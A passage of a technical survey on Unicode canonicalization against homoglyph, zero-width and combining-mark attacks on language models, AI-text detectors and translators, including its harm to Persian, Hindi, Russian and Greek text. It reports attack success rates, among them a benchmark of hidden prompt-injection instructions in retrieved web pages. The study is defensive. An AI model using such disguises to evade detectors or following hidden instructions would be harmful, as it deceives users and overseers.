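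An attacker can also add a combining mark that blends into the letter. An i followed by a combining dot above (U+0307) looks like a plain i, because the new dot covers the old one. Normalization and the skeleton both leave the mark in place. The Unicode Consortium suggests forbidding such combinations, along with repeated copies of the same mark and runs of more than four marks. In free text, it is safer to delete the extra dot than to forbid it, because legitimate text can contain it too. For example, Unicode's default rules produce this sequence when they convert the Turkish capital İ to lower case.

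Some marks are harder to handle. Freytag mentions the nukta, a small dot below a letter in Devanagari and related scripts, which readers may overlook on letters that don't normally take one. To delete only those dots, a canonicalizer needs a list of the letters that normally take a nukta.

### Searching for missing pairs by computer

Unicode's 172,808 characters form about 15 billion pairs, too many to inspect by eye, so researchers use programs to compare how the characters are drawn. *ShamFinder* (Suzuki, Chiba and colleagues, 2019), an early attempt, drew each character in a single font as a 32-by-32 grid of black or white dots. It counted two characters as look-alikes if at most four dots differed.

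In *Weaponizing Unicodes with Deep Learning*, Deng, Linsky and Wright (2020) trained a neural network to find look-alikes. They had few reliable examples of look-alikes, so they relied on two characters picked at random almost never resembling each other. The network learned to give similar values to drawings of the same character in different fonts, and dissimilar values to drawings of different characters. Two characters counted as look-alikes if their values were similar enough.

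More recent searches cover hundreds of fonts. In *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*, paultendo scored how closely small images of letters and digits from other scripts matched those of a to z and 0 to 9. *248 cross-script confusable pairs that no standard covers* uses the same method to compare twelve scripts with one another. Paultendo's search for two-letter look-alikes, which found ѹ, compared font outlines instead of images.

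| Search | What it compared | New look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Suzuki and colleagues | 52,457 characters with each other, in one font | About 13,100 pairs |
| Deng and colleagues | 116,294 characters with each other | 8,452 characters |
| paultendo, single characters | 12,555 characters with 36 letters and digits, in 230 fonts | 793 pairs |
| paultendo, across scripts | 22,581 characters from 12 scripts, in 230 fonts | 248 pairs |
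| paultendo, two letters | 676 two-letter combinations with about 133,000 characters, in 245 fonts | 571,738 pairs |

The totals differ so much partly because each search has its own threshold for what counts as a look-alike. None of the five full lists has a measured error rate, though each search gives some idea of how many entries are wrong.

Suzuki and colleagues came closest to measuring one. They paid online workers to rate pairs from 1 (very distinct) to 5 (very confusing). Pairs differing by four dots averaged 3.57 and pairs differing by five averaged 2.57, which supports the threshold. But the workers rated only look-alikes of Latin letters, while more than two-thirds of the characters on the list were Korean syllables. Most of the look-alikes for o were accented versions of o, which a canonicalizer shouldn't merge without good reason. The list still helped find suspicious domain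 names. Together with Unicode's file, it matched 3,280 registered .com names to popular sites they resembled, compared with 436 for Unicode's file alone.

The neural network classified about 90% of pairs correctly in a test where half the pairs were look-alikes, but in a real search almost none are. The 116,294 characters form about 6.8 billion pairs, so even one false alarm per million would add about 6,800 false pairs. Deng and colleagues accept that their list contains false positives and call for experts or surveys to check it. According to translit's documentation, about 89% of the letters they found are absent from Unicode's file, but we can't infer from this figure how many belong there.

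A canonicalizer needs groups of characters, not only pairs, and the network was less successful at forming groups. It scored 0.592 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with Unicode's groups. Leaving every character in its own group scored 0.430.

The score behind the 793 pairs is also hard to interpret. With the same method and threshold, only 49 of 1,418 pairs already in Unicode's file counted as highly similar. The score therefore conflicts with the judgment of the Consortium's editors on most of those pairs, and either could be a poor guide to what readers confuse. Nearly half of the new pairs contain a character that resembles l, i or j, since many scripts have a letter or digit that is little more than a vertical stroke. The method also enlarges every character to fill the same square, but paultendo's *When shape similarity lies* reports that 11.5% of scored pairs differ so much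 in natural size that a swap would stand out in running text.

The two-letter search has the loosest threshold. It matched "rn" with m in 95 fonts, but it matched "re" with m in 108, and few people would confuse "re" with m. It produced 1.5 million matches, counting each font separately, and paultendo considers only 24,169 (1.6%) close enough that they might fool a person. A developer could reasonably start with the 322 pairs that were close on average across three or more fonts, because adding the whole list to a canonicalizer would damage far more text than it protected.

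### Resemblance comes in degrees

Even an error-free search couldn't produce a perfect table. The hooked letter ƭ (U+01AD) resembles both f and t, but f and t don't resemble each other. ICANN's *String Similarity Evaluation Data for the New gTLD* (2025) grades pairs from 1 (identical or nearly so) to 5 (distinct), and gives both f–ƭ and ƭ–t a 2, "highly confusable".

A canonicalizer $c$ can't reproduce this pattern, because if $c(f) = c(ƭ)$ and $c(ƭ) = c(t)$, then $c(f) = c(t)$. Every canonicalizer therefore either wrongly merges f with t or fails to merge ƭ with at least one of them.

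| Treatment | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Merge all three | "fin" and "tin" become the same word |
| Merge ƭ with t only | "ƭin", written to look like "fin", becomes "tin" |
| Merge ƭ with f only | "ƭin", written to look like "tin", becomes "fin" |
| Leave all three apart | "ƭin" can imitate either word and matches neither |

The same problem arises whenever similarity is a matter of degree. Let $d(a,b)$ measure how different two characters look, and suppose readers overlook any difference up to $\varepsilon$. Two characters connected by a chain of $n$ such differences can differ by as much as $n\varepsilon$, which may be easy to see. Differing by at most $\varepsilon$ is therefore not transitive, although having the same canonical form is.

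Unicode's file merges the Turkish dotless ı with i everywhere, which turns "sınır" (border) into "sinir" (nerve). A canonicalizer can avoid this conflict by replacing ı with i only when it is followed by an accent that hides the dot. The accented versions then merge, and "sınır" stays unchanged. A similar rule wouldn't help with the hooked ƭ, because it resembles f and t whatever character follows.

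Systems that only flag suspicious pairs have more freedom than a canonicalizer, which must give each character a single form and can't reconsider it later. ICANN's data link h to n and n to v through Greek letters, partly because H and the Greek capital eta look identical, so its screening tool puts "how" and "now" in the same group of possibly confusing names. But the data give h–n a grade of only 4, and a panel of people makes the final decision. Whisper Security leaves out pairs that follow only from chains like this one.

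When a text has only a few ambiguous characters, a system can run the model on every possible reading, as Jones and colleagues did with typos. If "fin" and "tin" lead to the same answer, it doesn't matter which one the reader saw. Each additional ambiguous character can double the number of runs, so this is practical only when the text is short or ambiguous characters are rare.

### Accepting only approved characters

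Refusing any text that contains ƭ also solves the problem, because f and t are easy to tell apart without it. A system with an allow-list goes further and refuses text containing any character outside an approved set. For English, the set could be the 95 printable ASCII characters and the line break. The system would then refuse "emplѹer", "ƭin" and an i with an extra dot, as well as any look-alike that nobody has discovered or that Unicode hasn't added yet.

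Domain names show how much an allow-list can exclude. In *250,000 confusable pairs. 102 that matter for domain names*, paultendo starts with 249,976 pairs of similar characters from an outline search and applies the rules for what a domain name may contain, which leaves only 102 pairs at high confidence. Some of that drop may come from the confidence requirement, and some comes from rules about mixing scripts, which don't suit free text.

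The system has to refuse the text, since deleting the unapproved character would turn "emplѹer" into "empler" instead of "employer".

The check works best after canonicalization. If it runs first, it refuses every message with a curly apostrophe, which many word processors insert automatically. If it runs afterward, the canonicalizer has already replaced curly apostrophes, fullwidth letters and the known Cyrillic look-alikes. With $A$ as the approved set, the system becomes

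$$g(x) = \begin{cases} f(c(x)) & \text{if every character of } c(x) \text{ is in } A, \\ \text{refuse} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An unlisted look-alike from outside $A$ then causes a refusal instead of a different answer. This holds only if the table does not map ambiguous characters. If it maps ƭ to t, the disguised "fin" becomes "tin", which consists entirely of approved letters.

An allow-list does nothing about look-alikes inside the approved set. The PayPal scam of 2000 replaced an l with a capital I, and both are ASCII. In a mailing-list exchange about domain names, Nalini (2017) responded to the point that "corn" and "com" can look much the same by urging registries to try to detect such names anyway. The confusables file and the allow-list have nearly opposite gaps:

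| Disguise | In the confusables file | Refused by an ASCII allow-list |
|---|---|---|
| ѹ for "oy" | No, when paultendo checked | Yes |
| i with an extra dot | No | Yes |
| Capital I for l | Yes | No |
| "rn" for m | Yes | No |

Larger approved sets leave more of these pairs. Japan's .jp domain accepts basic Latin letters, digits, hyphens, the two Japanese syllabaries and a subset of Chinese characters. This rules out "ácm.jp", but Suzuki and colleagues note that the character 工 (U+5DE5) and the syllable エ (U+30A8) look alike and are both allowed. An attacker can imitate 工業大学 ("institute of technology") using only approved characters.

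A small character set makes the remaining look-alike pairs easy to find. The 95 ASCII characters form 4,465 pairs, which one person could check in an afternoon, and a program can compare every two-character combination with every single character. But merging the look-alikes is unsafe because it would turn different words into the same one, such as "AI" and "Al" or "modern" and "modem".

The main drawback of an allow-list is that it rejects legitimate text. An ASCII list rejects the name "Zoë", the euro sign, every emoji and nearly all writing in other scripts. Each character added to the list brings back some risk. For example, if the list accepts both ō and õ, readers may confuse them. Freytag reports an argument that the two can't be reliably told apart at ordinary text sizes.

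Allow-lists therefore suit account numbers, product codes and commands better than conversation. Short codes can even leave out confusing ASCII characters that English sentences need. Vehicle identification numbers, for example, omit I, O and Q.

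## What canonicalization does to non-Latin text

An ASCII allow-list rejects most of the world's writing. A canonicalizer accepts it but may change its meaning, because some characters that are noise in English are part of the spelling in other languages.

### Joiners that belong to the word

Most Arabic letters connect to the next one, and the zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) stops two adjacent letters from connecting. The Unicode Consortium's example is the Persian word for "a letter" (as in mail), which has a non-joiner between its fourth and fifth letters. Without it, the same six letters mean "names of".

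Indic scripts use joiners differently. A consonant normally includes a short vowel, and a sign called the virama removes it. The consonant then often fuses with the next one into a single shape. A non-joiner after the virama keeps the two apart, as in the Malayalam word for "eyewitness", which is incorrect without it. The zero-width joiner (U+200D) can make consonants fuse, as in the "Sri" of the Sinhala "Sri Lanka". The Consortium says the name is still legible without the space between its words but looks unacceptable without the joiner.

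The non-joiner is common in Persian. *H-Net++* (2025) reports that 89.2% of the documents in a mostly formal Persian collection contain one, usually in compound words, verbs and plurals. *Structural Stress and Learned Helplessness in Afghanistan* (2026) found it in 38% of survey responses in Dari, the Persian of Afghanistan. Informal writers often leave it out or type a space instead, according to *Connecting the Persian-speaking World through Transliteration* (2025). A model trained on Persian web text has therefore probably learned all three spellings of common words. Deleting the non-joiner from "I go" should then do little harm, but deleting it from "a letter" produces a different word.

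Some widely used models mishandle joiners. The tokenizer of the translation model mBART replaces the zero-width joiner with a space, which corrupts Sinhala, Kannada and Malayalam. *Beyond Vanilla Fine-Tuning* (2025) works around this by restoring the joiner in two frequent Sinhala letter combinations after translation. In *Don't Touch My Diacritics*, Gorman and Pinter (2024) report that the vocabulary of the multilingual model mT5 lacks both joiners, and suspect that an overly aggressive cleaning step removed them from its training data.

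Newer projects differ in which invisible characters they delete. *Institutional Books* (2026), which cleans scanned books in many languages, removes zero-width spaces but keeps both joiners. *HelaBERT* (2026), a Sinhala model, also keeps the joiners. The text library *grapheme-kit* (2026) deletes them in Tamil and has separate rules for Sinhala. *Evaluating In-Context Learning and Retrieval Strategies for Devanagari Post-OCR Correction* (2026) deletes the joiners from model output in the script of Hindi and Nepali, because some models insert them where they don't belong.

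### Rules for keeping a joiner

The Unicode Consortium publishes three rules for names that need joiners. A canonicalizer can adapt these rules by keeping the joiners that satisfy one and deleting the rest.

| Rule | Character | Where the rule allows it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Non-joiner | Between two letters that would otherwise connect | Persian "a letter" |
| A2 | Non-joiner | After a letter and its virama, with another letter following | Malayalam "eyewitness" |
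| B | Joiner | After a letter and its virama, unless a vowel sign follows | Sinhala "Sri" |

The full guarantee still holds for English under these rules. Latin letters have no virama and don't connect in the sense of rule A1, so a joiner inside "pay" never qualifies.

In other scripts, the guarantee holds only if every joiner the program keeps makes a visible difference. Rule A1 usually meets this condition, because breaking a connection normally changes the shapes of the letters. The other two rules often fail it in Tamil, which needs a joiner in only one specific case. Most of the Tamil sequences they permit look the same with and without the joiner, as the Consortium acknowledges. If a Tamil message has ten places where a virama stands between two consonants, each place can hold a joiner, a non-joiner or nothing, which gives up to $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ versions that the canonicalizer doesn't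 merge. The Consortium suggests allowing joiners in Tamil only in the one sequence that needs them, which would fix most of this problem.

The rules also exclude some joiners that change how text is displayed. In some scripts, a joiner before the virama has this effect, and a textbook may use a joiner to show how a letter looks in the middle of a word. The Consortium leaves out these uses because names rarely need them, but a chatbot may well receive a question about Arabic handwriting that does.

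Deleting the joiners that break a rule can also let an attacker change a word's meaning, which rejection doesn't. Suppose an attacker doubles the non-joiner in the Persian word for "a letter". The word looks the same, but neither non-joiner stands directly between two letters, so both fail rule A1. A program that tests both against the original text deletes both, and the model receives the word for "names of" instead. To prevent this, the canonicalizer should first delete all other invisible characters, then reduce each run of identical joiners to one, and then apply the rules.

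### Joined emoji and name variants

None of the three rules covers emoji. *Data interference* lists the code points behind several of them. The face with spiral eyes is encoded as a face with crossed-out eyes (U+1F635), a joiner and a dizzy symbol (U+1F4AB). Without the joiner, the reader sees a face that often means "dead", followed by a star. The emoji of two women kissing has eight code points, including three joiners. Without them, it appears as a woman, a heart, a kiss mark and another woman.

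A canonicalizer can keep these joiners by checking each sequence against Unicode's published list of emoji. This leaves a small gap in the defense, because a phone that lacks the combined emoji shows its parts separately, just as it would without the joiners.

Variation selectors in Japanese names involve a similar choice. The last character of one spelling of Watanabe, 邉 (U+9089), has many registered forms, and a selector specifies which one a family uses. Deleting the selector still leaves "Watanabe", so a language model loses almost nothing, but a bank that compares the name with an official register may lose a detail it needs. Even NFC, the milder composed form, replaces an older form of the character for "god" (U+FA19) with the ordinary one (U+795E). The bank should keep the original name in its records and give the model the simplified copy.

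### What happens to vowels when marks are removed

The accent-removing step in the "Zoë" example deletes nonspacing marks, a Unicode category that includes many Indic vowel signs as well as accents. In Hindi, this turns four different words into one.

| Word | Meaning | After deleting nonspacing marks |
|---|---|---|
| मूल | Root, origin | मल |
| मेल | Match, union | मल |
| मैल | Grime | मल |
| मल | Excrement | मल |

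Marks also make up a much larger share of text in Hindi, Tamil and Burmese than accents do in French. *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* (2026) reports that combining marks of all kinds make up 31% of code points in Hindi, 35% in Tamil and 50% in Burmese, but none in Korean or Amharic.

The best-documented damage is in speech recognition. OpenAI's Whisper model comes with a normalizer that simplifies transcripts before they are scored. For languages other than English, it replaces every combining mark with a space. In *What is lost in Normalization?*, Manohar, Pillai and Sherly (2024) scored the similarity of sentences before and after this step from 0 to 1. They also measured how much the step lowered Whisper's word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

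| Language | Similarity | Fall in error rate, original model | Fall in error rate, model tuned for the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.97 | 5.1 points | 4.5 points |
| Finnish | 0.95 | 3.2 points | 3.2 points |
| Hindi | 0.38 | 21.9 points | 10.7 points |
| Tamil | 0.00 | 41.5 points | 21.3 points |
| Malayalam | 0.00 | 152.2 points | 34.1 points |

The similarity scores come from one short sentence per language, so they are illustrations rather than estimates. The error rates are more convincing because they come from a full test set. (The original model's rate in Malayalam started at 287.4% because it added so many extra words.) Some of the fall in error rates is legitimate, since ignoring punctuation helps in every language. But the spaces also break words into fragments, which increases the word count that errors are divided by. They also hide real mistakes. If Whisper writes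 मेल for मूल, both become "म ल" and the mistake isn't counted.

Finnish text stays intact because the normalizer first applies NFKC, which joins letters and marks wherever Unicode has a combined character. This doesn't fully protect Yorùbá, which also uses Latin script but needs letters with both a dot below and a tone mark. Unicode has no single character for these combinations, and *Yorùbá in Unicode* (2026) explains that the Unicode Consortium's stability rules prevent it from adding them. The tone mark therefore stays separate, and the normalizer would replace it with a space in the middle of the word.

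Whisper's normalizer is still widely used. Kacprzak and Fraś (2026) report in *The Hidden Cost of Digits* that recent multilingual evaluations, including a public leaderboard, rely on it.

These figures measure damage to scoring, but the same loss affects models that read text. *NEPSEE* (Baral, Nepal and Basnet, 2026) tested three Nepali versions of BERT on judging the sentiment of tweets. All three lacked a settings file, so the software stripped accents by default. This deleted about 44.5% of the combining marks and left only 35% to 37% of words intact. Turning the default off raised macro F1 from 0.793 to 0.877 for NepBERTa and from 0.739 to 0.788 for a second model, but the third model's score fell from 0.817 to 0.721.

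Baral and colleagues traced the difference to training. They hid some words in each text and had the models guess them. NepBERTa guessed much better with the marks, and the third model guessed much better without them. The third model's training text had therefore probably lost its marks too. A canonicalizer that suits one Nepali model can harm another, and this test detects the mismatch without labeled data.

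For most languages, the safest policy is to standardize marks without removing them. Gorman and Pinter raised a Hindi grammar parser's score from 87.09 to 87.38 just by using a single encoding for letters that had two. They make an exception for scripts such as Hebrew and Arabic, where most texts already omit the vowel marks and deleting them can make sense for some tasks. Deleting Greek accents would make νόμος (law) and νομός (county) identical. The broader of the two sanitizers in *Antares-Smaug* removes combining accents only after Latin letters, which protects Hindi and Greek. Vietnamese accents also survive because the sanitizer first applies NFKC, which turns every accented Vietnamese letter into a single Unicode character. But Yorùbá loses the tone marks that NFKC can't join to their letters.

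### Russian and Greek after folding to Latin

The look-alike tables in earlier sections, such as the 47 pairs that Shill and Nandi chose, convert Cyrillic and Greek letters to Latin ones. A table that replaces а, е, о, р, с, у and х, along with the capitals М and Р, turns the Russian sentence "Москва — столица России" ("Moscow is the capital of Russia") into "Mocквa — cтoлицa Poccии". The sentence looks the same on screen, but 11 of its 19 letters are now Latin.

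Canonicalization damages Greek text in the same way. If the table covers α, ν, ο and the capital Ο, and the program splits off accents first, "Ο νόμος άλλαξε" ("The law changed") becomes "O vóμoς áλλaξε", with half of its 12 letters replaced.

Canonicalization replaces letters in every Russian and Greek message with look-alikes, as a homoglyph attack would. The invariance theorem still holds, since all disguised versions of the sentence about Moscow produce the same garbled string. But the model has to work from that string even when nobody has tampered with the message. Unless the developer retrains the model, its clean accuracy in Russian drops to its accuracy on heavily disguised text.

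Some Russian words consist entirely of letters that look like Latin ones. Canonicalization turns "сахар" (sugar) into "caxap" and "сор" (litter) into the English word "cop". Merging "сор" with "cop" reduces accuracy in both languages.

### Three remedies and the attacks they miss

The simplest fix is to replace look-alikes only in words that mix scripts. This leaves the sentence about Moscow unchanged, but it misses English words written entirely in Cyrillic letters, such as "ѕсоре". It also gives Russian users no guarantee if the program always converts look-alikes to Latin. If an attacker puts one Latin o into "Москва", the word becomes mixed and the program converts its other look-alikes too, but it doesn't change the original "Москва", so the two spellings still differ.

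The rule works better if it converts each word to its own script, which can be identified from certain letters. Lower-case f and t have no close Cyrillic look-alike in ordinary upright type, and ж and д have no close Latin one. An attacker who swaps only look-alikes can't change these letters, so they stay the same in every disguised version of a word. The "f" in "funding" marks the word as Latin, and the "к" and "в" in "Москва" mark it as Cyrillic under the table above. The program then converts every ambiguous letter to that script, which turns all disguised versions into the genuine word and leaves genuine words unchanged.

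Words such as "scope" and "сахар" may contain no settling letter, so the program can use whichever script has more settling letters in the whole message. Swapping look-alikes doesn't change that count either, so the guarantee still holds as long as the program always breaks ties the same way. An all-Cyrillic "ѕсоре" in an English email becomes Latin, and "сахар" in a Russian recipe stays Cyrillic.

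The surrounding text can make this rule choose the wrong script. If an English email quotes the Russian word "сор", the model will receive "cop" instead. A spammer can also add a long passage of real Russian, which turns an English "scope" elsewhere in the message into Cyrillic. The guarantee doesn't cover this attack because the added passage is visible, but few readers would notice it at the bottom of an advertisement.

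The Unicode Consortium similarly recommends using context to assess domain names. "Circle" has an all-Cyrillic look-alike, "сігсӀе", which is reasonable before the Russian ending .рф but suspicious before .com. The Consortium warns that checking only whether a word has such a look-alike would flag many legitimate words.

A second remedy is to detect the language first and choose the table to match. Some merges need this because the right target depends on the language, not just the script. For example, Arabic and Persian have separate codes for the letters kaf and yeh, which look the same in many positions. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) cites evidence that standardizing these letters improves language models and translation.

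But the guarantee then depends on the language detector, because the results may differ if the program applies the Russian table to the plain message and the English table to its disguised copy. *CHALIS* (2026), a test set for language identification, lists look-alike letters and text rewritten in another alphabet as sources of error. The detector should therefore use only features that a disguise can't alter, such as the settling letters or the skeleton. A fixed language setting for each account avoids the problem, but the program then misreads text from people who write in several languages.

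The third remedy is to keep the original text next to the canonical form. This protects records, names and anything the system shows to people, and it lets a reviewer correct decisions that were based on garbled text. It doesn't help the model interpret the text. Giving the model both versions would restore the meaning, but it would also expose the model to every disguise, including the all-Cyrillic ones.

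| Treatment | Disguises that get through | Ordinary text that changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fold every word to Latin | None that the table covers | Nearly all Russian and Greek |
| Fold to Latin only in mixed words | Words wholly in Cyrillic, Russian words with a Latin letter | Deliberate mixtures such as "Teχ" |
| Fold to the script of the settling letters | None that the table covers | Short foreign words in a longer text |
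| Detect the language from the raw text | Any that change the detected language | Text in a wrongly detected language |
| Give the model both versions | All of them | None |

### Which users bear the cost

Canonicalizing to Latin protects English speakers and does almost no damage to their text, but it garbles Russian and Greek. Persian, Sinhala and Hindi text can lose joiners and vowels. An ASCII allow-list rejects text in all five of these languages. Tests on English text can't detect these problems. Shill and Nandi counted how many untouched texts their table altered, but both of their collections were in English.

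Unicode's list of look-alikes, the confusables file, is also uneven across scripts. In *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap*, Nemecek, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied hidden watermarks made of look-alikes and invisible characters in 40 language varieties. They measured how much information a writer could hide by choosing among the look-alikes that Unicode lists, and found 4.78 bits per character for English and 0.57 for Khmer. Some of this difference is probably due to missing data, since they note that the confusables file is known to be sparse for Indic and Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters. Khmer may also have fewer look-alikes for an attacker to use.

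Applying Unicode's compatibility mappings and the full skeleton, along with standardizing spaces, reduced detection of the watermark to chance in all 40 varieties. This offers only limited reassurance, because the watermark's look-alikes came from the same tables used to remove them.

Their results do support folding look-alikes within a family of related scripts. Bengali look-alikes come mostly from sibling scripts such as Tirhuta, so using one in a Bengali word creates a mix of scripts. A mixed-script check cut the hidden capacity of substitutions by 47% in Bengali but only 6% in English, where mathematical and fullwidth letters pass the check. A developer could convert Tirhuta letters in Bengali words back to Bengali without involving Latin.

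Systems without canonicalization also fail these users. *TokSuite* inserted zero-width characters into Persian and Chinese text and found an average relative accuracy loss of 0.24 in Persian and essentially none in Chinese. In the Dari survey, which nobody had attacked, mismatched codes for kaf and yeh made a keyword search miss all 442 responses that mentioned school closures. Six columns of the dataset contained only zeros, and the software reported no error.

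The reply justifies canonicalizing Persian to standard Persian, which would have repaired the survey. It doesn't justify converting Russian to Latin letters or deleting Hindi vowels, since neither makes the text easier for a model to read. A developer who serves several languages should measure clean accuracy in each one, with the canonicalizer on and off, because an average dominated by English would hide the loss.

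## Test results for canonicalization, text recognition and learned repair

The most detailed recent tests of canonicalization use English, the language it damages least. Two of them, both from October 2026, involve detectors of AI-written text.

### False accusations caused by invisible characters

A detector scores each text and flags it as machine-written if the score is above a threshold. Shill and Nandi set the threshold for each of nine detectors so that the detector wrongly flagged about 1% of unaltered human texts. Earlier studies usually altered only the machine-written texts, but Shill and Nandi altered the human ones too, since ordinary editing and formatting can also leave odd characters behind.

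The table shows what zero-width characters did to five of the detectors on the RAID collection.

| Detector | Machine text caught, untouched | Machine text caught, attacked | Human text flagged, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 21% | 95% | 98% |
| Binoculars | 74% | 80% | 62% |
| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo | 69% | 6% | 2% |
| RADAR | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 23% | 0% | 0% |

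The log-likelihood detector scores a text by the probability a language model assigns to its tokens. Adding the attack's characters raised its detection rate for machine-written text from 21% to 95%, but it also flagged 98% of the human texts that contained the same characters, probably because a recurring character is easy to predict. RADAR and the RoBERTa classifier missed all the machine-written text that contained the characters.

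Shill and Nandi then deleted the zero-width characters, applied their table of 47 look-alike pairs, and ran NFKC. All nine detectors again caught the same share of machine text as before the attack. The log-likelihood detector's false accusation rate fell from 98.5% to 1.0%.

Cleaning restored 97% of the texts with inserted zero-width characters byte for byte. The other 3% differ from their originals only because NFKC also changed characters that were in the originals. The guarantee still holds for these texts, because the cleaned attacked text matches the cleaned original.

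Look-alike letters were harder to clean up. After cleaning, the detectors caught between 86% and 104% as much machine text as before the attack. The 104% is for RADAR, which caught about 173 of the 720 untouched machine texts, so the extra 4% is about seven texts. Most of the attacked texts still contained a few foreign letters after cleaning because the table lacks one Cyrillic capital, so the theorem doesn't cover them. They scored close to normal anyway, presumably because a few odd letters have little effect on a whole document's score.

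On the second collection, DetectRL, recovery ranged from 16% to 91%. The look-alike attack there also swaps words, which a character table can't undo. This is a more likely cause of the low recovery than gaps in the small table, because the larger Unicode list didn't restore detection either.

Cleaning also can't make a weak detector good. After cleaning, the log-likelihood detector went back to catching only 21% of machine-generated text. Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms cut Binoculars' detection rate from 74% to 30%, and cleaning had no effect on that attack.

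### Training on raw or normalized text

*DeBERTa-ConPara* recommends normalizing text during use but not during training, based on a comparison of eight versions of the detector. The developers submitted all eight to RAID's official test, which has 672,000 texts and secret answers. Half the versions included extra handcrafted features, which never helped. The table gives the results for the other four, with 1% of human texts wrongly flagged.

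| Training text | Text during use | Caught, all texts | Caught, untouched texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Normalized | 96.57% | 96.98% |
| Normalized | Normalized | 94.52% | 95.44% |
| Raw | Raw | 93.78% | 97.17% |
| Normalized | Raw | 79.48% | 95.28% |

The version in the first row caught 96.98% of machine texts, whether they were untouched, had look-alike letters or had zero-width spaces. The theorem predicts this equality if the canonicalizer merges every attacked text with its original.

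With a detector trained on raw text, normalization during use raised detection from 85.78% to 96.98% for look-alikes and from 73.80% to 96.98% for zero-width spaces, while the score on untouched text fell by only 0.19 points. These gains are large, but the paper's headline comparison overstates them. The paper reports rises from 11.05% and 1.12% to 96.98%, but the low figures come from a detector trained on normalized text and the high one from a detector trained on raw text, so the difference also reflects the change in training.

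Normalizing only the training text is the worst choice, because the detector is then first exposed to disguised text during an attack.

Whether normalizing the training data does harm is less clear when the system also normalizes text during use. The developers attribute the harm to the removal of duplicates, which left the detector without examples of those attacks. Those examples shouldn't matter much to a detector that receives only normalized text, because it never receives the attacks in disguised form. Of the 2.05-point gap between the first two rows, 1.54 points also appear on untouched text, which contains no attack to recognize.

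Chance could also explain part of the gap. Each version was trained only once, and three runs of one configuration with different random seeds spanned 10.68 points on the same measure. The versions with handcrafted features showed a larger gap in the same direction (7.27 points), which is some evidence that the effect is real. But on three other test sets, the detector trained on normalized text was slightly ahead, with an average accuracy of 93.35% against 93.14%. None of the eight versions was trained on normalized text with the duplicates left in, which would have helped to settle the question.

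The authorship study by Wang and colleagues recommends normalizing programs during both training and use. Its normalizer rewrites ordinary programs heavily, so a classifier trained on raw programs would receive unfamiliar input during use.

The pipeline in *DeBERTa-ConPara* changes most English text much less. In either case, a developer should normalize input text during use, and should also normalize the training data if the canonicalizer noticeably changes ordinary text.

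Normalization during use had the largest effect on the same two attacks in Fast-DetectGPT, a detector with a different design. It raised AUROC from 0.604 to 0.875 for zero-width spaces and from 0.683 to 0.873 for look-alikes. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random machine text above a random human one, so guessing gives 0.5.) AUROC changed by at most 0.025 for the other ten categories of text.

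### Hidden instructions in retrieved web pages

Canonicalization has a narrower effect on prompt injection, because an attacker can hide an instruction in a web page without any unusual characters. The January 2026 benchmark *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* has 6,200 pages and covers five places to hide an instruction. A search component retrieves passages from these pages and gives them to a language model, which is supposed to answer a user's question. The table shows how often the model followed the hidden instruction instead.

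| Hiding place | No defense | Page-code sanitizer | Unicode normalization | All defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden page elements | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Text placed off screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Labels for screen readers | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |

The normalization step, which applies NFKC and deletes control characters, cut the success of zero-width attacks by two-thirds and barely affected other attacks. The page-code sanitizer did nearly the reverse. The last column shows results with an added rule that every sentence of the answer must cite a retrieved passage. Normalization added about 5 milliseconds to a median response time of about one second, so there is little reason to leave it out.

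The zero-width character attack still succeeded in 7.8% of attempts, although a canonicalizer that deleted every such character should block it completely. Code blocks may explain part of this, because normalization sometimes left look-alikes and zero-width characters in them. These cases made up 31% of the failures that remained after the defenses.

Measurement error may account for some of the rest. A program judged whether the model had obeyed, and in a check against human raters it wrongly marked 43 of 840 harmless answers (about 5%) as obedient, so rates near 5% are hard to distinguish from zero. But when people relabeled a sample of the results, the average success rate changed by no more than 0.8 points.

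### Reading the text from an image

A system can also draw the text as an image and read it back with optical character recognition (OCR). The 2021 study that attacked eight language systems tested this on Facebook's English-to-French translator. The researchers resolved the control characters, drew each sentence in the font Unifont, read the image with the OCR program Tesseract, and gave the result to the translator. This stopped all invisible-character, reordering and deletion attacks, and most homoglyph attacks.

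This defense is itself a canonicalizer. Let $r$ draw a string as an image and $o$ read an image, and set $c(x) = o(r(x))$. Then

$$r(x') = r(x) \;\Rightarrow\; c(x') = c(x).$$

If two strings produce the same image, pixel for pixel, the translator receives the same text for both. This theorem holds even if the OCR program misreads the image, provided that it always misreads the same image in the same way. It needs no table of look-alikes. If the chosen font draws ѹ exactly like "oy", both become the same text.

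The guarantee covers only text whose rendered images match pixel for pixel. The OCR program, Tesseract, misread homoglyphs more often than ordinary letters, so the defense weakened as the number of substitutions grew. It also misread some unaltered sentences, which lowered the translator's baseline BLEU score by 6.2%. A more accurate OCR program should reduce that loss.

The test was also easier for the defense than a real attack, because the researchers reused 500 examples of each kind that they had made to fool the undefended translator. They did not adapt any of them to the OCR step.

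### Accents that fool visual readers

In 2023, several of the same researchers attacked the visual defense by inserting combining marks into text (Boucher, Blessing and colleagues, *When Vision Fails*). They chose the marks and their positions with the same trial-and-error search as in 2021. The table shows the damage from up to five marks per text.

| System | Measure | No marks | Five marks |
|---|---|---|---|
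| English-to-French translator behind OCR | Translation score (chrF) | 60.9 | 24.2 |
| IBM toxicity classifier behind OCR | Correct answers | 87.6% | 31.8% |
| German-to-English translator that reads images | Translation score (chrF) | 57.9 | 24.5 |
| Question answering with CANINE | Answer score (F1) | 67.6 | 5.0 |

Two marks pushed the toxicity classifier's accuracy below 50%, which is worse than chance. Google's CANINE processes code points rather than images. It has no tokenizer, but that did not protect it.

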